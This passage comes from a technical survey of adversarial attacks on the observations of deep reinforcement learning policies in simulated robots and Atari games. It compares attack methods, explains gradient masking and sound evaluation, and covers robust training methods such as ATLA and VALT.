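PGD's projection moves any input outside the permitted range back to its edge. With the step size $\eta=\epsilon/K$ that Zhang and colleagues used, the input never leaves the range, so the projection has no effect. On a linear score, PGD ends at the same point as FGSM. It can find a stronger attack when the gradient changes direction within the range, as it may for the fragmented Pong policies that Kos and Song mapped.

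Both attacks push a game player away from its preferred action. A robot's motor commands are continuous, so moving away from one exact command may do little harm, and the attacker needs another way to measure damage. Pattanaik and colleagues used a critic, a network that estimates the Q-function. Their original version took the gradient of $Q(\hat s,\pi(\hat s))$, which evaluated the action in the false state $\hat s$ instead of the robot's true state $s$. Zhang and colleagues give a corrected form, in which the attacker looks for the observation $\hat s$ that minimises $Q(s,\pi(\hat s))$ and so provokes the worst action for the true state.

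PPO learns a value function $V$ but no Q-function, so Zhang and colleagues had the critic-guided attack on PPO policies minimise $V(\hat s)$. This finds an observation that resembles a bad position, but the policy's response to that observation may be harmless in the robot's true position. For example, a robot whose observation shows it tipping over might take a corrective step that hardly disturbs its walk. This mismatch probably explains why the attack did less damage than random noise on Walker2d.

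Maximal action difference, or MAD, does without a critic. It searches for the observation that changes the policy's output the most, as measured by the KL divergence. For a PPO policy that outputs a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and fixed covariance $\Sigma$, this means maximising

$$\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big).$$

The idea behind MAD comes from Theorem 5, which bounds the loss in terms of the largest change in the action probabilities. A large change in the motor commands may still reduce the reward only slightly, and MAD does not account for this. The Walker2d policy kept 97% of its reward under this attack.

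Robust Sarsa returns to the critic but trains a new one for the test. The attacker watches the finished policy act and collects its states, actions and rewards. A network $Q_\theta$ then learns to minimise

$$\sum_i\big[r_i+\gamma Q_\theta(s_i',a_i')-Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\in B(a_i)}\big(Q_\theta(s_i,\hat a)-Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)\big)^2 .$$

The first sum is the ordinary Sarsa loss, which trains the critic to match the predicted value of each action to the reward that followed plus the predicted value of the next action. The second sum penalises jumps in the critic's prediction when $a_i$ is replaced by a nearby action from the small set $B(a_i)$. Such jumps are usually errors in the network, and they would send the attacker in the wrong direction. The attack then minimises $Q_\theta(s,\pi(\hat s))$ as before.

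The penalty made the attack much stronger on Walker2d and Hopper. With a critic trained on the first sum alone, the Walker2d policy still averaged 2,225, and the results varied widely between episodes. With the penalty, the average was 914. On Hopper, the average was 2,757 without the penalty and 779 with it. On the humanoid robot, however, the attack was stronger without the penalty, with an average of 716 compared with 1,036, so a careful tester would try both. Robust Sarsa also takes some account of later steps, because the critic predicts future rewards as well as the immediate one, but those predictions assume that no one attacks the policy after the current step.

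### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Since the attacker's problem is an MDP, an ordinary learning algorithm can train the attacker, and Zhang and colleagues (2021) used PPO to do this. Their adversary is a network that receives the true state and outputs a change to each reading, which the program reduces to fit the budget. Its reward is the negative of the robot's. It learns from whole episodes, so it can choose a change that does no immediate harm if that helps cause a fall later. It needs to run the policy many times but doesn't need access to the robot's weights.

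In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) identified a weakness in this design. The adversary must choose a value for every input, so with images its action has as many dimensions as there are pixels. Their attack, PA-AD, splits the work between a "director", trained by reinforcement learning, that selects what the policy should do wrong, and an "actor", which does not learn, that computes the altered observation that causes that mistake.

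Against a DQN player of Pong, the director only has to pick one of six joystick actions. If it picks $\hat a$, the actor searches for the observation that maximises

$$\pi(\hat a\mid\hat s)-\max_{a\neq\hat a}\pi(a\mid\hat s),$$

where $\pi$ stands for the network's scores, converted to probabilities. Against a stochastic policy, the director chooses which probabilities should rise and which should fall, and the actor pushes them as far as possible in that direction. Against a robot, it chooses a motor command and the actor gets as close to it as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues proved that the best possible director, together with an exact actor, forms a strongest attacker. In their experiments the actor takes a single FGSM step and the director is a trained network, so neither part is exact.

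The table compares the attacks on undefended PPO policies for four robots. These are different policies from the ones at the start of the section. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies for each robot, ranked them by their reward under the simpler attacks, and used the median one.

| Attack | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,472 | 3,167 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | 3,007 | 2,101 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
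| Critic-guided | 3,424 | 1,464 | 5,761 | 4,934 |
| MAD | 2,869 | 1,410 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| Robust Sarsa | 1,336 | 794 | 489 | 268 |
| Learned adversary | 1,086 | 636 | −660 | −872 |
| PA-AD | 804 | 160 | −356 | −2,580 |

The negative rewards mean that the attacker did more than stop the robot. Zhang and colleagues observed that Robust Sarsa typically left the Ant and HalfCheetah robots standing still, while the learned adversary made them run backwards. PA-AD was the strongest attack on three of the four robots, but the plain learned adversary was stronger on HalfCheetah. PA-AD's advantage was largest on Ant, which has 111 inputs compared with 17 or fewer for the others.

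The Walker2d policy in this table lost a third of its reward under random noise, whereas the earlier one lost 3%, even though both were trained with PPO and the attacker had the same budget. Testing a policy from a single lucky training run can therefore be as misleading as testing with a weak attack.

In Atari games, the plain learned adversary posed almost no threat. Sun and colleagues attacked a DQN player of Pong with a budget of 0.0002, about a twentieth of a brightness level. The plain learned adversary left it with 20 points out of 21, while the 2017 attack of Huang and colleagues reduced it to −10 and PA-AD, which also learns, reduced it to −21. Both learning attackers had the same number of training steps, but the plain one had not found a useful strategy by the end. In theory it would be the strongest attack given enough training, and a tester who relied on that would have wrongly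 called this policy robust.

Defences also look weaker under stronger attacks. Zhang and colleagues trained a Walker2d policy to react less to altered readings, and it scored 2,908 against the plain learned adversary but only 1,042 against PA-AD.

### A two-stage attack on DQN, A2C and PPO

Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to plan that takes less computation. They first train a "deceptive" policy in the unaltered game to collect as little reward as possible. In Pong, it would learn to miss every ball. The second stage, which needs no learning, uses FGSM or ten steps of PGD to alter each observation so that the victim's action probabilities come as close as possible to those of the deceptive policy.

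A small grid example illustrates the advantage of the two-stage attack. The best route and the worst route, which leads into a trap, both turn right at the same cell. An attacker who always pushes the agent away from its best action stops it from turning right there, which keeps it out of the trap. The two-stage attack leaves that step alone because the deceptive policy would also turn right.

The table shows their results for Atari games. Each cell gives the clean reward, the lowest reward under any of the simpler attacks they tried, and the lowest reward under the two-stage attack.

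| Game | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 9,402 → 158 → 14 | 13,564 → 156 → 47 | 16,999 → 331 → 127 |
| Pong | 20.5 → −21 → −21 | 21 → −21 → −21 | 20.6 → −19 → −21 |
| Space Invaders | 509 → 80 → 0 | 634 → 109 → 27 | 952 → 172 → 166 |
| BeamRider | 2,252 → 134 → 7 | 15,222 → 208 → 188 | 1,873 → 508 → 365 |

All three kinds of policy fail, but the columns cannot be used to rank DQN, A2C and PPO because the budgets differ between algorithms (in Pong, A2C faced eight times the budget that PPO did). At the chosen budgets, the simpler attacks were already enough to make these undefended players fail. A stronger attack matters more when the budget is tiny, as in Sun and colleagues' Pong test, or when the weaker attacks leave most of the reward intact, as on Walker2d.

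On the robots, the two-stage attack beat the learned adversary in three of four cases, again with HalfCheetah as the exception. It cut the PPO policy's score on Walker2d to −30. This cannot be compared with the score of 804 under PA-AD, because Qiaoben and colleagues list a budget of 0.15 for Walker2d, three times the usual one. The two-stage attack is also limited because its deceptive policy is trained as if it controlled every action, while the attacker can force only some of them. If the victim does not take the intended action at a crucial step, the rest of the plan may no longer work. PA-AD's director learns from what the victim does and can plan around such steps.

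### Gradient masking

Most of these attacks follow a gradient, so a policy can pass the test without being robust if its gradients are of little use for finding the harmful inputs that exist. This is called gradient masking. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), a defence can rely on gradient masking even when its designers tried to avoid it. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists several forms, including gradients that are too small or too large to use and gradients that depend on randomness during the test. This research concerns image classifiers, but the same failures occur in policies.

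The steep policy from earlier observes a number $s$ and moves up with probability $\sigma(1000(s-0.5))$. At $s=0.51$ that probability is 0.99995, and the loss $-\log\pi(\text{up}\mid s)$ has a slope of only −0.045. An attack that moves in proportion to the slope, with a step size of 0.01, would shift the input by 0.00045 and barely change the probability. FGSM uses only the sign of the slope and always moves by the full budget, so a small gradient does not stop it. With a budget of 0.015 it lowers the input to 0.495, where the probability of moving up is 0.7%.

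FGSM fails when the computed slope is exactly zero. At $s=0.52$ the probability differs from 1 by two parts in a billion, and the usual 32-bit precision rounds it to 1, so the output is saturated. If the software differentiates through this rounded probability, the slope and its sign are both zero, and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. PGD fails too, because the input never moves and each step computes the same zero slope. Yet a successful attack exists, since a budget of 0.03 is enough to bring the input down to 0.49, where the policy almost never moves up. Attacking the score $1000(s-0.5)$ before it is converted to a probability avoids the zero slope, because the score's slope is 1,000 everywhere. Starting from a random point within the budget would often work too.

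Some attacks have useless or misleading gradients because of their own design. MAD maximises the difference between the policy's responses to $s$ and $\hat s$. That difference is smallest at $\hat s=s$, so the gradient there is zero for any smooth policy, and Zhang and colleagues add random noise to each step to get the search moving. A DQN policy's hard choice of the highest Q-value also makes the gradient zero, which is why Huang and colleagues needed a softmax. In critic-guided attacks, the critic's gradients can mislead the attack even when the policy's own gradients are informative. The Walker2d policy was equally fragile whether the attack used a poor critic or a good one.

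*Fortified Networks* (2018) proposes two checks for masked gradients. The first is to compare white-box and black-box attacks. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if the black-box attack does more damage, the white-box attack is too weak. The second is to run PGD with an unlimited budget, which should always succeed. Researchers have also identified masked models with attacks that use no gradients, as *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) mentions.

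These checks need some care with policies, because reward depends on more than whether an action changed:

- The learned adversary works without the policy's weights and still beat Robust Sarsa, which uses them, on all four robots. By the first check, Robust Sarsa was too weak. The likely reason is its limited foresight, though, and not a masked gradient.
- An unlimited attack also fails against a policy that ignores its input, as the PPO driver in the RoAd-RL benchmark probably did.
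- PGD normally beats FGSM on a classifier, and the reverse is a warning sign. On the A2C player of Qbert, FGSM did more damage than PGD in all four of Qiaoben and colleagues' comparisons. This could be masking, but PGD may also have optimised a loss that does not track the reward. They tested each attack on only five episodes.

A defence can also pass the checks for gradient masking and still mask gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examines image classifiers with random noise injected into the network. The noise seemed to improve robustness against FGSM and PGD, but when the attacker averaged the gradient over many random draws, the noisy networks were less robust than the ones without noise. The random actions of TRPO, A3C and PPO policies do not mask gradients this way, because the sampling happens after the network has produced its probabilities,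 and the attacker can differentiate those directly. If a defence adds noise to the observations, the attacker does need to average.

### What a sound test needs

Serban (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, summarises the standards that Carlini and colleagues set for testing classifiers. A tester should be sceptical of good results, state the attacker's budget, and use attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence. Tests of policies should also include attackers that plan ahead, which take a lot of work to train well.

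For each policy in the 2021 experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained 30 Robust Sarsa critics and 100 to 200 learned adversaries with different settings, and reported the lowest reward. Such a search seems necessary. On the undefended Hopper policy, their Robust Sarsa attack left a reward of 794. When Qiaoben and colleagues ran the same attack on the policies that Zhang and colleagues had released, with a slightly smaller budget, it left 2,808. The smaller budget is unlikely to explain so large a gap, but a less thorough search for good settings might.

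An attack tuned against one defence can make another look more robust than it is. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (September 2026) compares the strongest 5% of attack settings for each of several defences and finds little overlap between them. Its own comparison uses 432 versions of the PA-AD attack. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) trains Robust Sarsa, the learned adversary and PA-AD separately for every policy, runs each attack for 1,000 episodes, and reports the lowest of the three results.

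The choice of policy matters as much. That second paper reports the candidate policy that did best under attack, which shows what a method can achieve but overstates what a typical training run will produce. The median of 21 runs is a fairer summary. Taking the lowest of several hundred averages understates performance under attack, since some will be low by chance. Over 50 episodes, the average for the learned adversary on Walker2d has a standard error of about 73. Rerunning the winning attacker on fresh episodes would remove this bias.

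The recent benchmark by Mohan and colleagues does not meet these standards. Its attacks all treat each observation separately, so the worst-case returns could be far lower than its scores.

### How realistic the strongest attacker is

The earlier objection that attacks on observations are impractical applies even more to these attackers. PA-AD requires the network's weights, and the learned adversary has to be trained over many episodes against the exact policy it will attack. An intruder with that access who can also rewrite every observation could probably do more harm by sending commands to the motors.

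Random noise is a closer model of ordinary sensor errors, and by that standard the first Walker2d policy was fine. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* favours judging a policy by the strongest attacks where rare failures are unacceptable. Elsewhere, it considers the worst-case return alone overly conservative and favours a measure that also includes more of the weaker attacks.

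This seems right, but researchers should choose a milder attacker before they see the results. Random noise is also not a reliable substitute for real errors, which often persist. A position sensor that reads slightly too far to the left may do so for minutes, and the resulting mistakes add up instead of cancelling out. Linking errors over time doesn't necessarily make an attacker weaker, either. Li and colleagues' review describes a 2024 attack that exploits such links to do further damage to policies trained to be robust.

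The case for a milder attacker is stronger during training, when the policy has to learn from its experience. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* notes that an overly aggressive attack can make the task effectively unsolvable, while the policy learns little from one that is too weak.

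## Training against an attacker

An image classifier becomes harder to fool if it trains on altered images with their correct labels. Researchers tried this method, called adversarial training, on policies as soon as the first attacks appeared in 2017. The simple version mostly failed, and later methods replaced its crude attacks with attackers that learn alongside the policy.

### The first attempts

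Kos and Song trained an A3C player of Pong on clean frames until it consistently got the best possible score. They then added random noise or FGSM changes to every frame, kept training the player until it scored well again, and froze its weights for testing. The retrained players resisted FGSM at some strengths. Those retrained on FGSM also coped with changes much larger or smaller than the ones they had trained on, and training on FGSM seemed to work better than training on noise.

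But the test used only FGSM, and Kos and Song warned that slower attacks that use optimisation to find a harmful change might still succeed. Their maps of the actions around a single frame support the warning. Retraining did not make the maps smoother and if anything fragmented them further, so harmful inputs probably remained close to the original frame. The players may have resisted FGSM because its single gradient step no longer reached those inputs, which would be a form of gradient masking.

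In the same year, Behzadan and Munir trained DQN players on several Atari games under attack. According to Zhang and colleagues, the two found that the players had difficulty adapting to the attacks during training. On Pong, the approach raised the player's reward under attack from −21 to −5 at best, so the player still lost.

Pattanaik and colleagues retrained agents under their own gradient attack, using DDQN and DDPG, an algorithm that learns a deterministic policy for continuous control. They then tested the agents under altered physics, for example with different cart masses and pole lengths in cart-pole. The retrained agents did better than ordinary ones over a wide range of settings, although both had trained for the same number of steps. A likely reason is that false observations cause wrong moves, so the agent practises recovering from awkward positions, which a heavier cart also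 causes. But the tests of the retrained agents used accurate observations, so they do not show whether the agents had become harder to fool.

### A test with stronger attacks

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO policies with the critic-guided attack applied in either half or all of the training steps. The table shows the average reward without an attack and under the most damaging of their five attacks.

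| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Half of the steps attacked | All steps attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 → 734 | 174 → 42 | 6 → 4 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 → 914 | −11 → −12 | −113 → −115 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 → 884 | 234 → 98 | 141 → 113 |

The policies trained under attack barely learned the task. They earned less without an attack than ordinary policies earned under the strongest one. Better settings might have recovered some of the reward, since Zhang and colleagues took their PPO settings from a search that others had run for ordinary training.

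DQN players kept more of their clean reward but were no more robust. When half of the training frames were attacked, the Pong player's clean reward fell from 21 to 10, and a PGD attack still reduced its reward to −21. The RoadRunner player earned 22,944 without an attack and 14 with one.

The results for DDPG are similar, though less uniform. On Hopper, attacking every training step cut the clean reward from 3,302 to 973 and the attacked reward from 606 to 24. Attacking half of the steps raised the attacked reward slightly on two of five tasks and lowered it on the others. The clean rewards listed for agents attacked on half of the steps are identical to those of the undefended agents on all five tasks. This looks like a copying error, so the effect on clean reward is unknown.

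### Why the recipe from image classification fails

For a classifier with weights $\theta$, adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\eta\|\le\epsilon}J(\theta,x+\eta,y)\Big].$$

The images $x$ and labels $y$ come from a fixed collection. An altered picture of a dog keeps the label "dog", and a mistake on one picture has no effect on the next. The corresponding problem for a policy is

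$$\max_\pi\min_\nu\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s_t)).$$

During training against an attacker, the states $s_t$ depend on both the policy and the attacker. If the attacker makes a walking robot fall after ten steps, the training data consist of short walks that end in falls, so the robot learns nothing about later steps.

The attacker can also prevent the agent from discovering what earns reward. Suppose a game gives its first reward after 20 correct moves in a row. An agent that moves correctly 90% of the time succeeds in about one attempt in eight. If an attacker lowers that rate to 60%, it succeeds in about one attempt in 27,000.

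The Walker2d results suggest that learning failed even though the task was possible. The critic-guided attack reduced the reward of an already trained Walker2d policy by less than 1%, so a policy can walk under such an attack. But training under the same type of attack produced a robot with a reward of −11. The comparison is not exact, because the attack follows the agent's own critic and therefore changes during training.

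A policy under attack also has no equivalent of a correct label. If the attacker shows the same false reading in two states that require opposite actions, a policy that sees only the current observation cannot act correctly in both. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2021 that an agent facing a fixed attacker has a partially observable decision problem. Past observations and actions can help the agent choose, but an ordinary PPO policy does not use them.

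Finally, the training attacks were weak. In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues noted that most of them followed the gradient of a critic, and that training against such attacks is not enough to resist stronger ones. The same attack can disrupt exploration early in training, so that the policy never finds the reward, and still be too weak to expose the weaknesses of a skilled policy.

### Physical forces as the attack

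An attacker that learns together with the agent can, in principle, grow stronger as the agent improves. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) used this idea in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL). Their attacker applied forces to the simulated robot rather than changing its observations. The attacker's reward was the negative of the robot's, and the two took turns learning, both with TRPO.

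If $b_t$ is the force and $\mu$ the attacker's policy, each step of the game is

$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\qquad b_t\sim\mu(\cdot\mid s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t,b_t).$$

The robot always sees its true state. It learns to act well after a push, which also helps when its mass or the friction of the floor changes. But neither the training nor TRPO's limit on each update compares $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ with $\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)$ for a false observation $\hat s$.

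This practice could even make false observations more harmful. Suppose a walking robot learns to step forward quickly whenever a push tips it. If an attacker alters its readings so that it appears to be tipping while it is upright, the same quick step may make it stumble. However, having practised recovering from pushes, the robot might also recover better from that stumble. Pattanaik and colleagues' results suggest that practice with false observations can help with changed physics, but they do not show that practice with changed physics helps with false observations.

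### Alternating training with a learned adversary

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues applied the idea of a learning opponent to observations. Their method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), uses the same kind of adversary as their attack on finished policies. It repeats two stages:

1. Hold the adversary fixed. The policy plays with altered observations, and PPO updates the policy to raise its reward.
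2. Hold the policy fixed. The adversary plays against it, and PPO updates the adversary to lower the policy's reward.

The adversary is no longer needed once the policy is trained. Zhang and colleagues also gave the policy an LSTM, a network with memory, so that it could compare the current reading with earlier ones. For example, if a robot's position appears to jump further than the robot could have moved, the memory may help the policy discount the reading. They found that policies with memory were more robust than those without it.

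A learned adversary can also teach the policy to avoid situations where a mistake would be serious. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, give the example of a valley with two bridges. An agent that sees clearly should take the short, narrow bridge, but in fog the longer, wider one may be better. Training with an attacker that plans ahead can teach the agent to choose the wide bridge, because it experiences what happens on the narrow one. Making the agent less sensitive to small changes in its input does not by itself teach it this choice.

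Nakanishi and colleagues compared ATLA with undefended PPO and with PA-ATLA, which replaces ATLA's adversary with the director and actor of PA-AD. They trained eight policies per method and attacked the median one in several ways, including about seventy training runs for the PPO-based adversaries. The table gives the average reward over 20 episodes, both without an attack and at its lowest under any attack, and the number of environment steps in millions.

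| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,917 → −128 | 3,018 → 871 | 3,895 → 540 | 5,628 → −404 |
| ATLA | 5,082 → 3,504 | 3,484 → 1,806 | 3,948 → 2,359 | 5,433 → 2,408 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,137 → 3,235 | 2,522 → 1,020 | 3,370 → 1,625 | 5,350 → 2,700 |
| Steps, PPO | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Steps, ATLA and PA-ATLA | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

ATLA at least doubled the worst score on every robot, and it noticeably lowered the clean reward only on HalfCheetah. It needed twice as many environment steps because the adversary has to play its own episodes. Part of the gain may come from a training penalty for reacting to altered inputs, which was also included in ATLA on three of the robots and in PA-ATLA on all four. On Ant, PPO with this penalty alone had a worst score of 3,196, better than either method and with half the steps.

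### Stronger attackers do not always train stronger policies

In Nakanishi and colleagues' comparison, training against PA-AD (PA-ATLA) worked better than training against the plain learned adversary only on Ant, the robot with by far the most inputs, even though PA-AD was the stronger attack on most robots. On Hopper, PA-ATLA's worst score was barely above that of undefended PPO.

ATLA policies also remained vulnerable to the kind of attacker they had trained against. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the most damaging attack was a new adversary of the same design, trained with PPO. On Walker2d it was one trained with SAC, and on Ant it was PA-AD. During training, each policy had faced one adversary that was still learning, whereas the testers could train many adversaries against the fixed policy and keep the most damaging.

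Alternating updates may also never converge. Suppose a ball goes high or low with equal probability, and the attacker can either report its direction correctly or swap the two. If the attacker always swaps, the policy learns to do the opposite of what it sees. The attacker then does better by reporting correctly, so the policy learns to follow the report again, and the attacker returns to swapping. The stable solution is for the attacker to swap half the time, so that the policy can do no better than guess. Small updates slow the cycle but may not end it. If training stops while the policy is doing the opposite of what it sees, the policy will miss every ball when no attacker is present.

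The attacker in this game has much more power than one with a small budget for altering a robot's sensor readings. The game still shows why it can matter when training stops, and why success against the latest adversary is poor evidence of robustness. Nakanishi and colleagues likewise suspect that alternating training falls short in practice because the two sides are hard to balance.

### VALT and training from stored experience

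ATLA is also difficult to combine with SAC, which learns from fewer environment steps than PPO because it reuses stored experience. The adversary needs fresh episodes against a policy that stays fixed for a while, but SAC changes its policy continually. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid this problem with VALT (virtual alternative training), which does not train the attacker on episodes of its own.

The method relies on the fact that the attacker's gain is the agent's loss. SAC already trains a critic $Q(s,a)$ to predict the agent's return. If that prediction includes the effect of future attacks, the attacker's value for showing $\hat s$ in state $s$ is

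$$-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big].$$

The critic therefore serves both sides. Leaving out SAC's entropy terms, its training target is

$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat s'\sim\nu(\cdot\mid s')}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s')}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where the agent chooses its next action from an altered observation $\hat s'$ but the critic evaluates that action in the true state $s'$.

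VALT also softens the attacker. Instead of always showing the worst observation, the attacker chooses $\hat s$ with probability

$$\nu(\hat s\mid s)\ \propto\ p(\hat s\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}[Q(s,a)]}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $p$ is uniform over the permitted observations. On Walker2d and Ant, Nakanishi and colleagues set the temperature $\tau$ to 4. If two observations lead to expected returns of 300 and 296, the attacker then shows the worse one 73% of the time. With returns of 300 and 280, it does so more than 99% of the time.

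One version, VALT-SOFT, trains a network to imitate this distribution. The other, VALT-EPS, mixes random changes with the result of two PGD steps and gradually increases the share of PGD from zero to one. Both versions also train the policy on the altered observations.

As another comparison, Nakanishi and colleagues built SAC-PPO, which alternates between training a SAC agent and a PPO adversary, as ATLA does. The next table shows each method's clean reward and worst score, with steps in millions.

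| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, undefended | 10,985 → −51 | 3,199 → 2,979 | 5,866 → 337 | 6,583 → −1,953 |
| SAC-PPO | 7,487 → 1,823 | 3,359 → 3,198 | 3,493 → 1,343 | 6,351 → −354 |
| VALT-EPS | 6,027 → 4,647 | 3,297 → 3,212 | 5,901 → 3,442 | 6,332 → 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 5,881 → 3,584 | 3,228 → 2,986 | 5,604 → 4,981 | 6,719 → 2,757 |
| Steps, SAC and VALT | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
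| Steps, SAC-PPO | 6 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 13 |

On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the better version of VALT clearly beat ATLA's worst score with roughly a tenth of the environment steps. On Ant, VALT-SOFT and PA-ATLA scored about the same. The difference was 57, less than the standard error of VALT-SOFT's average, which is about 290.

Undefended SAC lost only 7% of its reward on Hopper, leaving little for a defence to recover, but it lost more than 90% on the other three robots. SAC rewards the policy for entropy throughout training, and Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that this helps when the alterations are small. If so, the protection is unreliable, because the alterations allowed on Walker2d were even smaller than those allowed on Hopper.

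Robustness reduced clean reward most on HalfCheetah, where VALT-EPS earned 45% less than SAC. Under random noise with the same budget, undefended SAC earned slightly more than VALT-EPS (6,411 compared with 5,900). Someone who expects only random sensor errors on this robot would do better without the defence.

The testers could also guide PGD with SAC's critic, which rates individual actions, but for PPO they had only the cruder value function. This difference makes the SAC-based methods look somewhat worse in comparison with PPO. On Ant, PGD damaged VALT-SOFT more than any learned adversary did, so even seventy training runs did not find the strongest attack.

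Adversarial training was not always the best choice either. On Walker2d, SAC with only the penalty for reacting to altered inputs had a worst score of 5,180, slightly above VALT-SOFT's. On Ant, SAC with only the penalty scored 68 and VALT-SOFT without the penalty scored 74, while VALT-SOFT with the penalty, the combination in the table, scored 2,757. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that the attacker can learn from the agent's value estimates only if the agent's policy is smooth enough.

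### How much of the training to attack

VALT can learn from episodes with or without attacks, because it also applies the attacker to stored experience. Nakanishi and colleagues used this to vary the share of steps with altered observations during data collection. VALT-SOFT without the extra penalty scored as follows on HalfCheetah.

| Share of steps attacked | Clean reward | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
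| None | 9,083 | 1,290 |
| Half | 7,782 | 2,660 |
| All | 6,100 | 3,329 |

More attacks during data collection made the policy more robust but steadily lowered its reward when it was not under attack. With no attacks during data collection, the policy's worst score was low, even though its updates still used altered observations. Those updates covered only states the policy had reached with accurate observations. An attacked robot ends up in other states, on which the policy had trained little.

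On Ant, three of eight runs became stuck with a poor policy when every step was attacked, compared with two of eight in most other settings. Nakanishi and colleagues then started the attacker at a temperature of 1,000, which makes its choices almost random, and lowered the temperature to 4 during training. All runs learned reliably, and the worst score of the median policy rose slightly, from 2,908 to 3,022. There were too few runs to establish the difference, but the results fit the explanation that a strong attacker prevents a policy early in training from collecting useful experience.

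Removing the attacker from the policy's updates but not the critic's caused a different failure. With the policy trained only on accurate observations, VALT-EPS on Ant ended with a clean reward of 3. Nakanishi and colleagues think that the critic kept predicting losses the policy never learned to avoid, so its predictions grew steadily more pessimistic. Removing the attacker from only the critic's updates did much less harm. The policy still learned to run, though with the extra penalty in place its worst score was lower than full VALT's.

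### Attacks that leave some of the reward within reach

In January 2026, *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* proposed adjusting the attacker's strength to each state. If the only route to the goal crosses a narrow bridge, an attacker that hides the edge of the bridge makes the task impossible, so the agent learns nothing from the attack. An equally strong attack on open ground would be good practice. Weakening the attacker everywhere would make learning easier, but it would also remove that practice in states where the agent can cope.

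The method limits how much value an attack may destroy. Let $Q_{\text{clean}}$ be the best achievable value without an attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best achievable value under the strongest attack. A permitted attack must leave a policy that has adapted to it with a value of at least

$$Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big(Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big).$$

If the two values are 100 and 20 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, a value of at least 68 must remain achievable. With $\alpha=0$ the attacker may do as much damage as it can, and with $\alpha=1$ it may do none.

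The choice of $\alpha$ also determines how much clean reward the agent should give up for safety. Suppose that a safer route is worth 90 without an attack and 40 under the strongest one. If the attacks on both routes go as far as the rule allows, the safer route is worth $40+0.6\times50=70$, and the agent should prefer it to the first route. If the safer route were worth only 30 under the strongest attack, this value would fall to 66 and the agent should take the first route. With $\alpha=0.6$, the agent should give up a point of clean reward only if doing so improves the worst case by more than 1.5 points.

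A deep network cannot compute these best values exactly, so the method uses a slowly updated copy of the policy and trains critics to predict the copy's return for each size of attack. At each step, the program tries 40 sizes and finds the largest one that satisfies the rule according to the critics. It then draws the actual size at random, so that 99% of draws are below this value and the average is about a fifth of it. The limit on the damage therefore depends on how accurate the critics are.

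The experiments started from a SAC policy that had trained for 20 million steps on HalfCheetah, and continued for another 30 million under attack. Three kinds of training attacker gave different results:

- An attacker of constant size produced a specialist that resisted attacks of that size but did worse against much weaker or stronger ones. Kos and Song had found the opposite on Pong, where practice with one FGSM budget also helped against others.
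- An attacker of random size produced a policy that coped with a wider range.
- The reward-preserving attacker worked best with $\alpha=0.6$. In the main comparison, this policy earned more than the other two kinds at every attack size, and also earned more without an attack.

With other types of attack, a specialist sometimes did slightly better at the attack size it had trained on, but did worse without an attack or under stronger attacks.

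These results support matching the attack to what the agent can handle, but they come from three training runs per setting on a single robot. The test attacks took one gradient step or added random noise. The experiments did not include new learned adversaries, to which ATLA policies had remained vulnerable. Training also took 50 million steps, fifty times as many as VALT used on HalfCheetah, although the two studies measured the attacker's budget in different norms and their scores are not comparable.

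## Penalising sensitivity during training

Training under attack can stop an agent from finding the reward, because the attacker also influences which states the agent reaches. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by letting the agent act on accurate observations and adding a penalty to the training loss. For each state the agent visits, the penalty measures how far an attacker could move the policy's output by altering the observation. The penalty follows from their Theorem 5, which bounds the lost reward by the largest change that a permitted alteration can cause in the policy's output. They called the resulting "state-adversarial" algorithms SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN.

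### A penalty for each kind of policy

Total variation distance is awkward to compute for most distributions, so for PPO they replaced it with an upper bound based on the KL divergence:

$$D_{TV}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}} .$$

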